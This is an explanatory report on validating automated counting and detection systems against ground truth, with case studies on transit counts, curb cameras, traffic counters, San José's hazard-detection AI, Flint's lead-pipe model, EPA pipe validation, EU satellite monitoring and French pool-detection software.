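If observers miscount, an automatic passenger counter that misses 8 percent of passengers can pass the check while one that is only 2 percent out fails. Observers probably make the most mistakes when a crowd boards through several doors at once, and the Federal Transit Administration recommends a separate observer for each door on busy trips. In New York's 2005 count of homeless people, teams missed about 30 percent of the pairs of decoys placed to test them, partly because some teams never reached the site.

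An agency can estimate its observers' error rate by having two people watch the same door and note the time of each boarding without conferring. Suppose the first records 95 passengers, the second records 90, and 86 are on both lists. The first observer found 86 of the second one's 90, or about 95.6 percent. If that rate holds for everyone who boarded, there were about 95 / 0.956, or 99 passengers. The logic is the same as with decoys, except that the agency uses each observer's list to check the other's. The estimate will be too low if both observers tend to miss the same passengers, such as short people standing behind tall ones in a crush at the door.

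Tired observers are likely to miss more, so an error rate measured in the first twenty minutes may not hold three hours later. One-hour counts like the MTA's limit the problem. An agency that needs longer shifts can have the second observer join near the end and check whether the two lists differ.

Visible staff also change the behavior they are sent to measure. Mass Transit's *MTA continues to make progress to combat fare evasion across its system* reports the MTA's claim that evasion is 36 percent lower at stations with gate guards. If uniformed checkers had the same effect, they would record a rate of 8.6 percent at a station where the true rate was 13.5 percent. Their effect is probably smaller, since guards are there to deter people and checkers only watch. In Boston, the MBTA, the regional transit authority, began posting staff at subway gates in September 2025. Streetsblog Massachusetts'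 *MBTA’s $2.4 Million Fare Enforcement Team Issued 117 Warnings, Zero Fines* (2026) reports that payments per detected entry then rose slightly on all four lines. The agency admitted that the effect of its staff was hard to quantify.

A lower evasion rate during the checkers' visit does little harm if they are testing whether video software counts evaders correctly, because the camera records the same people they see. It does matter if the agency uses their count to estimate evasion when no checkers are present. An agency with cameras can measure the visit's effect on evasion by comparing the software's count during the visit with its counts at the same hour on other days. The software doesn't have to be accurate for this, as long as its errors are similar each day.

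Boston also gives a rough idea of the cost. The MBTA's program has 16 fare staff and costs $2.39 million a year, or about $72 per paid hour if they work full time. At that rate, the MTA's 600 one-hour counts would cost about $43,000 a quarter, or $86,000 if checkers spend as long traveling as counting. The MTA estimated that it lost $285 million to subway fare evasion in 2022, so sending more checkers would cost little compared with the losses they help it estimate. A 50-trip test of bus counters, with two people on each one-hour trip, would cost about $7,200 before travel.

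### Visits prompted by doubtful results

Outside investigators can send observers too. The Massachusetts inspector general, Jeffrey Shapiro, had a team watch a weekday commute at stations on Boston's Green Line, which runs partly along streets. *MBTA Spent Millions to Stop Fare Evasion, is it Working?*, by the Boston television station WHDH, reports that between 79 and 100 percent of riders who boarded through a back door didn't pay. Shapiro was criticizing the MBTA's fare collection, not testing its sensors, but his team's findings are hard to reconcile with the agency's account of success. The MBTA said that fare collection had risen by 35 percent at the stations where it first placed fare staff. It had placed them only at stations with gates, and Shapiro urged it to send them to the 65 street-level stations without gates.

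The two sets of figures can both be right. More fares can come from more passengers as well as from less evasion, and the MBTA's ridership had grown. Shapiro's figures cover only back doors during one commute. If 30 percent of riders used those doors, 79 percent of them didn't pay, and everyone at the front paid, evasion on those trains would be about 24 percent. To get a rate for the whole line, his team would have needed to count at every door and at randomly chosen times. It would also have needed to decide how to classify someone with a valid monthly pass who doesn't tap it, because a ratio of taps to boardings counts that person as an evader.

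New York's new fare gates would be a good place for a similar visit. In March 2026 the MTA published preliminary figures showing that evasion fell by 19 to 70 percent at seven stations after it installed the gates. Later that year it announced an average reduction of 35 percent at all 20 stations in the trial, according to Mass Transit's *New York Gov. Hochul unveils results of MTA subway fare gate pilot*. The MTA did not explain in either announcement how it counted evaders before and after. The gates have sensors, and the MTA improved how well they detect people during the trial. If those sensors supplied the later figures, part of the reported drop could come from the new counting method.

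Fare evasion probably did fall at the stations with the largest recorded drops. At one of them the rate went from 15.1 to 4.6 percent. For a change in counting alone to produce that drop, the new count would have to miss more than two-thirds of evaders. The evidence is weaker at the station where the rate fell from 2.1 to 1.7 percent. The MTA plans to install gates at 150 stations for $1.1 billion, beginning with another 20. It could send plainclothes checkers to those 20 before the work starts, and again at the same hours a few months after it ends.

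## Video labeled by people as the reference

Agencies often record video and have people label it later, noting each vehicle or passenger and the time, because video can be replayed. An observer at a bus door sees each passenger only once, so if two people squeeze on together and the observer isn't sure whether to write down one or two, nobody can look again.

Labelers can pause, rewind and read off the time of an event to the second. A second person can label the same footage without seeing the first person's answers, and the two can then replay every case where they disagree. If the agency finds its definition of an event was unclear, it can fix the definition and count again.

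Labelers can't see anything outside the frame or behind a truck, and they can't walk around a van to look for a permit. Footage from the camera under test also can't show what that camera missed, so a separate camera at another angle provides a better reference.

Labeling is also expensive. Lan and Zhao (2026), in *Developing a Standardized Acceptance Framework for Traffic Count Devices*, report that a contractor quoted $21,000 to count and classify the vehicles in 20 hours of highway video. That is $1,050 per hour of video, about 15 times the hourly cost of Boston's fare staff. But no one could sort 2,000 vehicles an hour in each lane into 13 classes by watching from the roadside.

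### Five camera systems in Bellevue

Bellevue, Washington, wanted cameras that could detect when a vehicle was at the curb and how long it stayed, so that the city might eventually charge for curb space or enforce the rules automatically. In May 2021 it tested systems from four companies and a University of Washington laboratory along a downtown street. The city's *Curbside Technology Performance Assessment Report* (2022) gives the target as 95 percent accuracy. The city set it this high because drivers would dispute wrong charges and it wanted the cameras to be about as accurate as electronic toll systems.

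The city's team put up four cameras of its own. Staff and consultants then reviewed 25 hours of footage, five hours a day from Monday to Friday, and wrote down when each vehicle arrived and left and which stall it used. The street has no painted stalls, so the team drew them on reference images and gave these to the vendors. A vehicle counted as parked once it had stood still for five seconds. The team added this rule after two practice rounds, during which vendors could recalibrate their equipment.

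The team tried several matching rules and published results for two of them:

- Under the strict rule, the arrival and departure times both had to be within 30 seconds of the reference, and the stall had to be right.
- Under the loose rule, either the arrival or the departure had to be within two minutes, and the vehicle only had to be in the right zone. A zone had room for 3 to 13 vehicles.

The city identifies the vendors only by letter in its results.

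| Vendor | Stops in the reference | Stops the system reported | Matches, strict | Matches, loose | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 | 130 | 33 | 66 | 26.6% | 61.9% |
| B | 108 | 280 | 14 | 100 | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| C | 72 | 83 | 58 | 66 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| D | 154 | 154 | 108 | 132 | 68.9% | 85.3% |
| E | 72 | 96 | 51 | 65 | 61.4% | 80.7% |

No vendor met the target under either rule. The ranking of vendors is less certain, because they did not all monitor the same zones, and some zones may have been harder than others.

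Accuracy here counts periods when the curb was empty as well as stops. Under the strict rule, Vendor C's system matched 58 stops and 84 empty periods, with 25 false alarms and 14 misses, so its accuracy was (58 + 84) / 181, or 78.5 percent. Each empty period counts once, whether it lasts three minutes or a whole afternoon, so this figure is not the share of time for which the system was right. Precision and detection rate are easier to interpret, and for Vendor C they were 70 and 81 percent under the same rule.

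### How close is close enough

Suppose a car parks at 10:00 and leaves at 10:20. A camera system detects both events, but its clock is one minute fast, so it records a stay from 10:01 to 10:21. Under the strict rule, neither time is close enough, so the evaluator counts one miss and one false alarm. If this happened with 100 cars, the system would score zero for both precision and detection rate, even though it had found every car and measured the length of every stay exactly.

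Bellevue asked the vendors to synchronize their systems, but the clocks still disagreed, and in the early rounds the team couldn't tell whether a system was inaccurate or its records were just hard to match. The city recommends checking the clocks throughout a trial as well as at the start. An evaluator who suspects a clock error can also shift all of a system's times by the same amount and see whether the number of matches jumps. It is best to work out the shift on separate footage, because choosing the shift that scores best on the test footage will also count chance matches.

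Under a loose rule, records with small clock errors still count as matches, but so do some records that are wrong. Vendor B's system reported 280 stops when there had been 108. Its detection rate under the loose rule was 93 percent, the highest of the five, because with so many records, some will fall within two minutes of a real arrival or departure by chance. Only 28 percent of its loose matches had a length of stay within 30 seconds of the true one.

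The city's team concluded that the strict rule was appropriate, partly because matched stays were much closer to their true length under it. This is a weak argument because the rule requires both ends of a stay to be within 30 seconds, so its length can't be wrong by more than a minute, as the team partly acknowledges. The finding that all five systems measured duration well under the strict rule therefore means little, and for Vendor B it is based on 14 of 108 stops.

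Even the one-minute limit doesn't hold in the published figures. Vendor C's strict matches were off by almost a minute on average, although about 97 percent of them were within 30 seconds. For both figures to be right, at least one stay must have been off by more than 14 minutes, and the strict rule should have excluded it. Somebody probably made a mistake in the matching, which is easy to do with spreadsheets from five vendors in different formats.

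Vendor D's accuracy rose by 16 points under the loose rule and Vendor E's by 19, so timing or stall errors must explain a good part of their low strict scores. The team nevertheless argued that the choice of rule made no meaningful difference for vendors C, D and E. A city needs the right stall and the right times to bill by the minute, but not to find out how full a block is at lunchtime. The team thought that the three better systems might be good enough for collecting that second kind of data.

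### Virginia's test for traffic counters

Evaluators can avoid matching individual vehicles by comparing how many pass in each 15-minute interval. A clock that is a minute off then causes much less error. If 100 cars pass in every interval, about seven will be recorded in the next interval, but about seven from the previous one will take their place.

Lan and Zhao of the Virginia Transportation Research Council used this approach to develop a test for new traffic counters. Virginia has more than 500 permanent count stations, about 300 of which rely on sensors in the pavement. Crews have to close lanes to repair these sensors, and resurfacing often destroys them. Vendors now offer roadside cameras with software that counts vehicles and sorts them by type, and the state needs a standard way to decide which ones to accept.

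The researchers first needed to know how good the existing stations were. They compared one station with labeled video, using the weighted absolute percentage error:

WAPE = sum of |recorded count − true count| over all intervals / sum of true counts

Here is an invented example for one hour:

| Interval | True count | Recorded count | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 196 | 4 | 2% |
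| 2 | 100 | 104 | 4 | 4% |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 190 | 190 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 500 | 498 | 10 | |

The weighted error is 10 / 500, or 2 percent. A plain average of the four percentages would be 6.5 percent, mostly because of two missed cars in a quiet interval, and it couldn't be calculated if any interval had no cars. Comparing only the hourly totals would give an error of 0.4 percent, because the errors in the first two intervals cancel out. The weighted error keeps errors in different intervals from canceling out, but errors within an interval still can. If a counter misses a motorcycle and counts a long truck twice in the same 15 minutes, the error for that interval is zero.

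The evaluator then compares a new counter with the station in eight steps. If the counter fails any step, the test ends.

| Step | Data | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours of clear weather | Total volume within 5% |
| 2 | Dawn, dusk and night for 30 days (180 hours) | Volume within 5% in 135 hours |
| 3 | Three busiest hours on 30 weekdays (90 hours) | Volume within 5% in 67 hours |
| 4 | 24 hours of clear weather | Total error across 13 vehicle classes under 5% |
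| 5 | 24 hours of clear weather | Error under 5% for each of three groups of classes |
| 6 | Same hours as step 2 | Each group within 5% in 135 hours |
| 7 | Same hours as step 3 | Each group within 5% in 67 hours |
| 8 | At least 4 hours each of heavy rain, fog and snow, half of it at night | Within a looser limit, probably 10% or 15% |

The 5 percent limit came from a survey in which 26 people described 72 uses for traffic counts. They wanted 95 percent accuracy for 27 of those uses and 99 percent for 18, so a counter could meet the limit and still be too inaccurate for a quarter of the uses.

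Lan and Zhao tried the procedure on a video detector, Device A, on Interstate 77 near Fancy Gap. It passed the first seven steps. In step 2, for example, it was within 5 percent of the station in 153 of 180 hours. It did well in rain and fog, but in snow at night its total was off by 12 percent and its counts of trucks and buses by 15 percent. Whether it passed depends on the limit for bad weather, which nobody had set. An agency should set that limit before the trial, since otherwise people can choose a limit that gives the answer they want. The snow result came from three hours of data, although the procedure calls for four.

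Lan and Zhao warn that the figures are for demonstration and may not exactly match the real data, so these results illustrate the procedure but aren't good evidence about the device. In a separate comparison, the device's speed readings on clear days averaged about 12 mph below the station's. The researchers weren't sure whether the device had been calibrated for speed, but a counter that passes a test of volume can still produce bad records of something else, such as speed.

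### When the reference is wrong

ASTM International, a standards body, recommends that reference equipment be at least ten times as accurate as the device under test, where possible. Its standard for traffic monitoring also calls for two or more people to label the video, and to start again if their results differ by more than a tenth of the device's permitted error. If the device is allowed an error of 5 percent, two people who count about 1,000 vehicles could differ by no more than 5.

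Virginia's count station falls far short of a tenfold margin. Its weighted error against more than 40 hours of labeled video was 1.92 percent for cars, motorcycles and light trucks, 3.4 percent for buses and single-unit trucks, and 4.7 percent for the heaviest trucks. Lan and Zhao consider the 5 percent limit defensible because it is above all three figures. They argue that a tighter limit would reject good counters for disagreeing with a flawed station.

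This can happen at 5 percent too, just as miscounts by staff on a bus can fail a good passenger counter and pass a bad one. If the station misses 47 of 1,000 heavy trucks, a counter that records 1,010 fails and one that records 910 passes. In a milder example from Lan and Zhao, a device passes although it is about 6 percent below the true count, because it undercounts by 3 percent relative to a station that itself undercounts by 3 percent.

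The station's errors also explain why a counter has to be within 5 percent in only three-quarters of the hours in steps 2, 3, 6 and 7. The station itself was within 5 percent of the labeled video about 75 percent of the time, so Lan and Zhao don't expect a new counter to agree with it more often than that. But a perfect counter would also agree with the station only about that often, so it could fail, while a counter that made exactly the same errors as the station would always pass. If a perfect counter had a 75 percent chance of agreeing with the station in each hour, independently of the others, its odds of reaching 135 hours out of 180 would be only slightly better than even. In practice its chances are probably better, because errors tend to average out over an hour.

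The researchers also checked whether the station did worse at night or in snow and found no statistically significant difference. For some combinations of light and weather they had only four hours of video, or 16 intervals, so the station could be noticeably worse in snow without the test detecting it.

They use the station as a reference despite all this because it saves money. Labeling the 306 hours covered by the eight steps would cost $321,300 at the contractor's rate. For $42,000, an agency could instead label 40 hours chosen at random from the trial, compare the new counter directly with the video, and use the station only to look for problems in the other 266 hours.

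### Software that helps the labelers

Lan and Zhao made labeling faster with a program that includes an object detector, software that finds vehicles in each frame of a video and follows them as they move. It works as follows:

1. The labeler draws a line across each lane on the screen.
2. When the middle of a vehicle crosses a line, the program pauses the video and shows a picture of the vehicle.
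3. The labeler chooses its class and confirms the lane.
4. If the labeler notices a vehicle that the detector has missed, they can draw a box around it and add it by hand.

People therefore classify the vehicles, but the software mostly determines which vehicles they look at. If the detector misses a car hidden behind a truck, the video keeps playing, and the labeler has to spot the car unprompted. After an hour of waiting for the program to stop at each vehicle, labelers may not be watching closely between stops. Lan and Zhao say that their labelers added vehicles by hand, especially in snow and when trucks blocked the view, but they don't say how many vehicles the labelers added or overlooked.

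Missed vehicles matter most when the system under test also uses a camera and an object detector, because both detectors may fail on the same dark car in the rain. The car is then missing from both the reference and the system's records, so the evaluator sees no error. Virginia's procedure partly avoids this by using the labeled video to check the station and then comparing the new device with the station. But label errors still affect the estimate of the station's error, which was only 1.92 percent for light vehicles. If the labelers overlooked 2 percent of those vehicles, the error in the reference would be as large as the station error being measured.

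An agency can estimate how much a detector and its user miss together by having someone label a random sample of the footage with the detector turned off. If that person finds 300 vehicles in ten minutes of video and 6 of them are missing from the labels made with the detector's help, the detector and its user missed about 2 percent. This takes little work, because a few short clips from each kind of light and weather are enough to reveal a serious problem.

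### San José's 97 percent

San José, California, has tested software that looks for potholes, trash and other hazards in video from city vehicles. In the first phase, the city mounted GoPro cameras on a parking enforcement vehicle, according to Government Technology's *San Jose to Expand AI-Powered Road Safety Pilot*. The city's 2025 news release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, gives the accuracy as 97 percent for potholes and 88 percent for trash or debris.

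The release doesn't explain what "accuracy" means. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that city staff compared test footage with the software's detections instead of relying on the vendors' statistics. The summary calls the 97 percent a "true positive rate," which normally means the detection rate, though people also use the term loosely for precision. If staff looked only at flagged images, the figure can only be precision.

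Neither document gives the number of potholes, the number of false alarms or a separate figure for misses. The accuracy figure is much less certain if the sample was small. If the software was right about 32 of 33 potholes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 84 to nearly 100 percent. If it was right about 970 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 96 to 98 percent.

Even a true detection rate of 97 percent would apply only to potholes visible in the footage. Staff seem to have reviewed the same video that the software analyzed, whereas Bellevue set up its own cameras. A pothole under a parked car, or on a street the vehicle never drove on, would not count as a miss. Most of the footage came from one of the city's council districts, so the result may not hold on streets with different pavement or more shade.

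The news release also leaves out the weaker results. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the software was 70 percent accurate for recreational vehicles and 12.5 percent accurate for vehicles that people were living in. The second figure could come from as few as eight cases, since 12.5 percent is one in eight. The software also could not reliably identify cars parked for more than 72 hours, because it lost track of any that had moved slightly. Labelers would have trouble with lived-in vehicles too, since a video of a parked van often doesn't show whether anyone sleeps in it.

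Some hazards have the same problem. In *Fellowship Field Notes*, from Data-Smart City Solutions at Harvard, a fellow working in San José's city government points out that illegal dumping and junk left out for collection look alike on camera. Two labelers could agree that a mattress on the curb was illegal dumping and both be wrong. If the city keeps a list of collections residents have booked, that list would be a better reference than a third labeler. There were also concerns that the software might mistake homeless encampments for trash, and a crew acting on that error could throw away someone's belongings.

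These errors have probably done little harm so far. Thorpe (2025) reported in *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot* that the city was still testing the technology and had not changed how it responded to hazards.

For the second phase, the city compared the software with reports from residents. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* reports that the software flagged nearly 70 percent of issues before residents reported them, and detected 50 percent more non-pothole hazards than residents did. The 70 percent figure leaves out hazards that neither the software nor any resident noticed, so it isn't a detection rate. The 50 percent figure could include false alarms. If residents reported 100 hazards and the software flagged 150, but 40 of the software's flags were bags of leaves awaiting collection, the software found only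 110 hazards.

Residents' reports would be more useful as a test for misses, because they don't depend on the camera. Staff could confirm that the reported potholes existed, then count how many the software had recorded on streets where its vehicle had recently driven. The result would still be skewed toward potholes that people notice and bother to report, which are probably larger and so easier for the software to find.

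## Inspecting a random sample of places

Because no camera can show what a buried water pipe is made of, someone has to dig down to it or, for the part that enters the house, look in the basement.

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it to keep old pipes from corroding, and lead got into the drinking water. Two years later the city started replacing service lines (the pipes that connect homes to the water main) that contained lead or galvanized steel. Nobody knew which homes had these hazardous pipes.

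### Flint's paper records

Officials eventually found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with a set of annotated maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's records with what inspectors and digging crews saw.

| Material in the city's records | Homes checked | Copper throughout | Some lead or galvanized steel |
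|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 75% | 25% |
| Copper and lead | 1,076 | 10% | 88% |
| Galvanized steel or other | 2,094 | 5% | 93% |
| Lead | 84 | 29% | 68% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 7% | 90% |

A quarter of the homes listed as "copper" had a hazardous pipe. Homes listed as "lead" were copper throughout more often than homes listed as "unknown," so a record of lead was a weaker sign of danger than no information. The copper records were probably more accurate across the city than they appear in the table, because crews mostly dug where they expected to find lead.

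The same bias affected early estimates of how many lines needed replacing. In the first 171 excavations of a phase that began in August 2016, crews found lead in the public part of the line at 165 homes, although the records showed lead at only 40 percent of them. Using the crews' findings and the city's records, the researchers estimated that between 20,600 and 37,100 lines needed replacing. Crews had replaced nearly 11,000 when the work ended in 2025, according to *Fighting the Tide of Watered Down Justice* by NRDC, the environmental group that took the city to court. Empty houses, about a third of Flint's homes, explain part of the gap. The early digs were also concentrated in three neighborhoods, at homes that officials had picked because they were likely to have lead.

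### How the model chose where to dig

Abernethy and colleagues knew these homes didn't represent the city and asked for a cheaper way to check others. Crews began using a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, leaving a small hole beside the pipe. Each hole cost as little as $250. Contractors received about $2,500 for a full excavation that found only copper and $5,000 for one that ended in a replacement. At those prices, checking every home with a hydrovac first saves money if more than 10 percent of them have safe pipes.

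The researchers' method then worked in rounds:

1. A program that combines many small decision trees estimated the probability that each home's line was hazardous. The most useful information was the home's age, value and location, but the old records also helped.
2. A second model adjusted the estimates for each voting precinct. Where crews had dug few holes, it kept the precinct's estimate close to the city average.
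3. Hydrovac crews inspected homes chosen partly at random, with more weight on those where the prediction was uncertain.
4. Replacement crews went to the homes with the highest probabilities.
5. The results went back into the model before the next round.

Flint only partly followed this approach. The researchers could largely choose which homes got hydrovac inspections, and they picked both representative samples and homes of particular interest. They had less influence over replacements, which were politically harder to direct. Through September 2017, 81.2 percent of replacement visits found a hazardous pipe. The full method reached 98 percent in a simulation, but it chose mostly among homes that crews had already dug up, about three-quarters of which had hazardous pipes.

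The researchers also tested the model on 1,606 of those homes, which they had kept out of its training data. They report a false-positive rate of 3 percent and a false-negative rate of 27 percent, but these figures fit their other results only if swapped. The model would then have caught 97 percent of hazardous lines, as the researchers state elsewhere, and wrongly flagged 27 percent of safe ones. It would also have labeled about 300 homes safe, and roughly one in eight of those had a hazardous pipe. That share matters more than the 97 percent to a family deciding whether to drink the water. It would probably be lower across the city, where hazardous pipes were less common.

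### Digging where the model predicted little lead

At the end of 2017, Flint hired the engineering firm AECOM to run the program, and AECOM stopped using the model. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews inspected 8,833 homes through 2017 and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70 percent. In 2018 they checked 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or 15 percent.

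The mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted digging in every ward, and later at every house on the selected blocks. Residents had complained when crews worked at a neighbor's house and skipped theirs, and AECOM's project manager said people would not trust a computer model to tell them their pipes were safe. Some of the decline in the hit rate was therefore deliberate, and some was inevitable because crews had already replaced many of the pipes that were easiest to predict.

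Results by ward give a better idea of what the model could do. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted lead at 80 percent of homes, and found it at 156. In the Second Ward, one of the two where the model predicted the least lead, they dug at 1,220 homes and found it at 46, or 4 percent. Digging there was a poor way to remove lead quickly, but it was the largest test anyone had made of places where the model predicted safe pipes. The results supported the model's ranking of the wards, but a crew following the model might not have reached those 46 homes for years.

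If every fruitless dig in the Second Ward cost $2,500, the city paid about $64,000 to find each lead pipe there, not counting the cost of replacing it. The same calculation gives about $110 in the Fifth Ward. Hydrovac holes at $300 each would have lowered the Second Ward figure to about $8,000.

But in mid-2018 crews found lead in pipes that had seemed to be copper. A hydrovac hole exposes only a short length of pipe, and some lead had gone unnoticed, so Weaver ordered a return to full excavation. The ground truth from the small holes had been wrong in the more dangerous direction, because when lead is missed, a family is told its pipe is safe.

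The city agreed to use the model again in 2019 under a settlement described in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. The hit rate then rose from 15 to 70 percent, according to the model's developers, whose company, BlueConduit, has publicized the figures. The ward results make the rise plausible, but a hit rate measures precision and can't show how many hazardous pipes the crews missed.

The developers' estimates of the total were less reliable than their ranking of homes. In a court filing described by Route Fifty, one of them, Eric Schwartz, estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Crews had replaced 6,228 by the end of 2017 and nearly 11,000 by the end of the program, so they found fewer than 4,800 after 2017. Even the low end of his estimate was too high, unless hazardous pipes remain at homes that nobody dug up. BlueConduit also claims that 20,000 excavations confirmed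 its estimate that about half of Flint's homes had such pipes, but in the digs that Route Fifty reports through 2018, the share was 40 percent.

### A national check on pipes recorded as safe

A 2024 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule requires most cities and towns to replace their lead pipes within ten years. It also requires water systems to inspect a random sample of the pipes that their inventories list as "non-lead," a process called validation (EPA fact sheet, 2024).

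A water system starts with all its non-lead service lines and removes three groups:

- lines with a record showing installation after the federal lead ban took effect on June 19, 1988, or after an earlier state or local ban
- lines that someone has already seen from the outside at two or more points
- lines that replaced lead or hazardous galvanized pipes

The rest form the validation pool. It includes pipes that the system classified from other old records, from an inspection at a single point, or from what crews found in similar houses nearby. It would also include any pipe that a statistical model had classified as non-lead. Flint's copper records were wrong often enough to give good reason to doubt these classifications.

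A system with fewer than 1,500 pipes in its pool has to inspect a fifth of them. In larger pools the required number rises only slowly, so the share that inspectors see shrinks quickly:

| Example pool | Inspections required | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pipes | 200 | 20% |
| 2,000 pipes | 322 | 16% |
| 5,000 pipes | 361 | 7% |
| 30,000 pipes | 381 | 1.3% |
| 60,000 pipes | 384 | 0.6% |

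Inspectors must see the outside of each chosen pipe at two or more points. If the city owns one part of the pipe and the homeowner owns the other, inspectors must look at both parts. They can dig, open the meter pit or look at the pipe where it enters the building. Checking two points is better than relying on a single small hole, as Flint did, although inspectors would still miss a short piece of lead between the points.

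Suppose a city has 30,000 pipes in its pool and finds that 4 of the 381 it inspects are lead. That suggests the pool has about 315 lead pipes, though the true number could plausibly be from about 85 to 800. The city must correct its inventory, report the four locations and the method that misclassified them to the state, and take any action the state requires. EPA advises the city to work with the state to determine whether the errors are isolated. If they aren't, the city may have to relabel some pipes as unknown and investigate further.

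The fact sheet sets no error rate at which an inventory fails, so states could treat the same four errors very differently. Sorting the results by method would be a good first step, because the overall error rate of 1 percent could hide differences between methods. If all four errors were among 60 pipes that a model had classified, for example, the model misclassified 7 percent of them, while the other methods made no errors on the remaining 321.

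If inspectors can't get onto a property, the water system draws another pipe at random. This keeps the number of inspections up but can bias the result, for example if absentee landlords are harder to reach and own older buildings.

Water systems on the standard schedule also have until December 31, 2034, about seven years into the replacement period, to finish the check, so a family whose lead pipe is recorded as copper could unknowingly drink from it until then. Systems that finish an equally strict check before November 1, 2027, can ask the state to waive the requirement, which gives them some reason to start early.

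The rule is being challenged in court, but Kutzing and McProud, of the engineering firm CDM Smith, write that it remains in effect during the case. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, argues that EPA has no authority over pipes on private property and that ten years is too short. Associated Press' *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026) reports that the administration told a federal appeals court in February that it would defend the rule. The court heard arguments on September 30, 2026. A ruling against EPA on private property could weaken validation, because inspectors would have less reason to look at the homeowner's part of the pipe.

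On August 21, EPA issued guidance on identifying and replacing lead pipes, despite concerns from environmental activists (Willson 2026, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*).

### Satellite monitoring of European farms

European Union farm payments depend partly on how much land a farmer works and how the land is used. Member states used to check a 5 percent sample, with visits to the fields. According to a European Environment Agency presentation, the monitoring introduced from 2017 instead uses software and satellite images to follow every parcel all year, mostly without a field visit. If a farmer has declared wheat, for instance, the software checks whether the images show the growth and harvest expected of wheat.

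The images have pixels 10 meters across. A strip of land 15 meters wide may not contain a whole pixel, in which case every pixel that covers it also includes some of the neighbor's crop or a hedge. In early guidance, the European Commission told countries to assess how much such small parcels mattered before replacing their old checks.

Member states test the monitoring every year by checking its results on a random sample of parcels. If the software flags 4 percent of parcels, a random sample of 500 contains about 480 that it accepted and 20 that it flagged. This is a reasonable way to look for parcels that the software wrongly accepted, but 20 flagged parcels are too few to measure precision. Inspectors can settle whether a field is wheat or barley by visiting it, but if they only look again at the same satellite images, they may repeat the software's mistake.

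An older yearly check covers the register of agricultural land, which supplies the parcel boundaries used in the monitoring. According to the European Commission, member states have since 2010 sampled registered parcels, had people examine their boundaries and contents in recent images, and compared the errors with set limits. After the EU's auditors questioned the costs and benefits of this check, the Commission changed the sampling for 2017. The new method covered 15 percent more zones without adding to the member states' inspection work. The wider coverage was probably an improvement, because neighboring parcels tend to have similar errors.

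A good result in the register check is weak evidence that the monitoring software is accurate. A field's boundary can be correct to the meter even if the farmer never planted the crop listed on the application.

### Undeclared swimming pools in France

French homeowners pay property tax on private swimming pools, and some don't declare them. *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences* (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025), a report for the National Assembly, describes how the tax authority, DGFiP, looks for these pools with software called Foncier innovant. The national mapping agency photographs the whole country from the air every three years, in enough detail to show objects 25 centimeters across. The software outlines what look like pools and compares them with the owners' declarations. A tax official checks every mismatch before the authority writes to anyone.

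More than 60 percent of the detections are false alarms. The software has mistaken farm tarpaulins and solar panels for taxable structures, and it sometimes assigns a pool to a neighbor whose house is closer to it. DGFiP told the two legislators that it had chosen a setting that allows this many false alarms because a stricter one would have missed untaxed property.

That is a sensible choice as long as the officials check carefully. By June 2023, after the program had expanded to all of mainland France, the authority had contacted more than 120,000 owners. If 60 percent of the detections behind that campaign were wrong, officials looked at about 300,000 detections and rejected about 180,000. At five minutes per detection, the checks would take around 16 people one year. The authority expected about €40 million in additional tax for 2024, and the whole program cost €35 million over several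 years.

The officials can't always tell from a photograph whether a pool is taxable. A pool is taxable if the owner can't move it without demolishing it, and a sturdy above-ground pool may look the same from an airplane as one set in concrete. Officials often have to write to the owner, who knows whether the pool can be moved but would avoid the tax by saying it can.

Unions and the ministry disagree about how the program affects surveyors' work. Union representatives told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that the software places buildings inaccurately on the land registry map, and that surveyors might end up mostly checking its output on a screen. The number of registry surveyors had fallen from 1,156 to 816 in ten years. DGFiP answered that it had reaffirmed their role and recently increased recruitment. One local office said its staff were reluctant at first but found that the software saved them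 time. Both accounts can be true, because the software can save time on pools and still leave fewer people who know how to measure a building on the ground.

The dispute was sharper in Réunion, a mountainous French island in the Indian Ocean. ActuIA reported doubts about whether the software would work on such terrain, and concern about the lack of surveyors to verify its results. DGFiP delayed using the software overseas, partly because it had to be trained to distinguish blue roofs from pools. DGFiP says it has solved these problems, and it began using the software there in late 2024.

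None of these checks shows how many pools the software misses. Officials review only its mismatches, so they don't review a pool under trees or inside a building, and a pool built just after a flight can stay out of the photographs for up to three years. The authority could get a first estimate at almost no cost by testing the software on the many pools that owners have already declared. If the software finds 9,000 of 10,000 declared pools in one area, its detection rate there is about 90 percent. The rate for undeclared pools may be lower, since some owners may not declare a pool because they hope nobody can see it.

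Independent checks become more important in the next phase, in which DGFiP is extending the software to all buildings and using the aerial photographs to update the registry map. Surveyors used to draw that map from measurements on the ground. The photographs show the edge of a roof, which may extend well beyond the walls. Once the map contains outlines from the photographs, comparing the two can no longer reveal that kind of error.

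### The cost of looking where the system found nothing

In Flint, local politics was the main reason crews dug at hundreds of homes where the model predicted safe pipes. The US pipe rule requires such visits, and the EU's yearly test includes cleared parcels because it selects from all parcels at random. Pirès Beaune and Amiel describe no comparable check for French pools.

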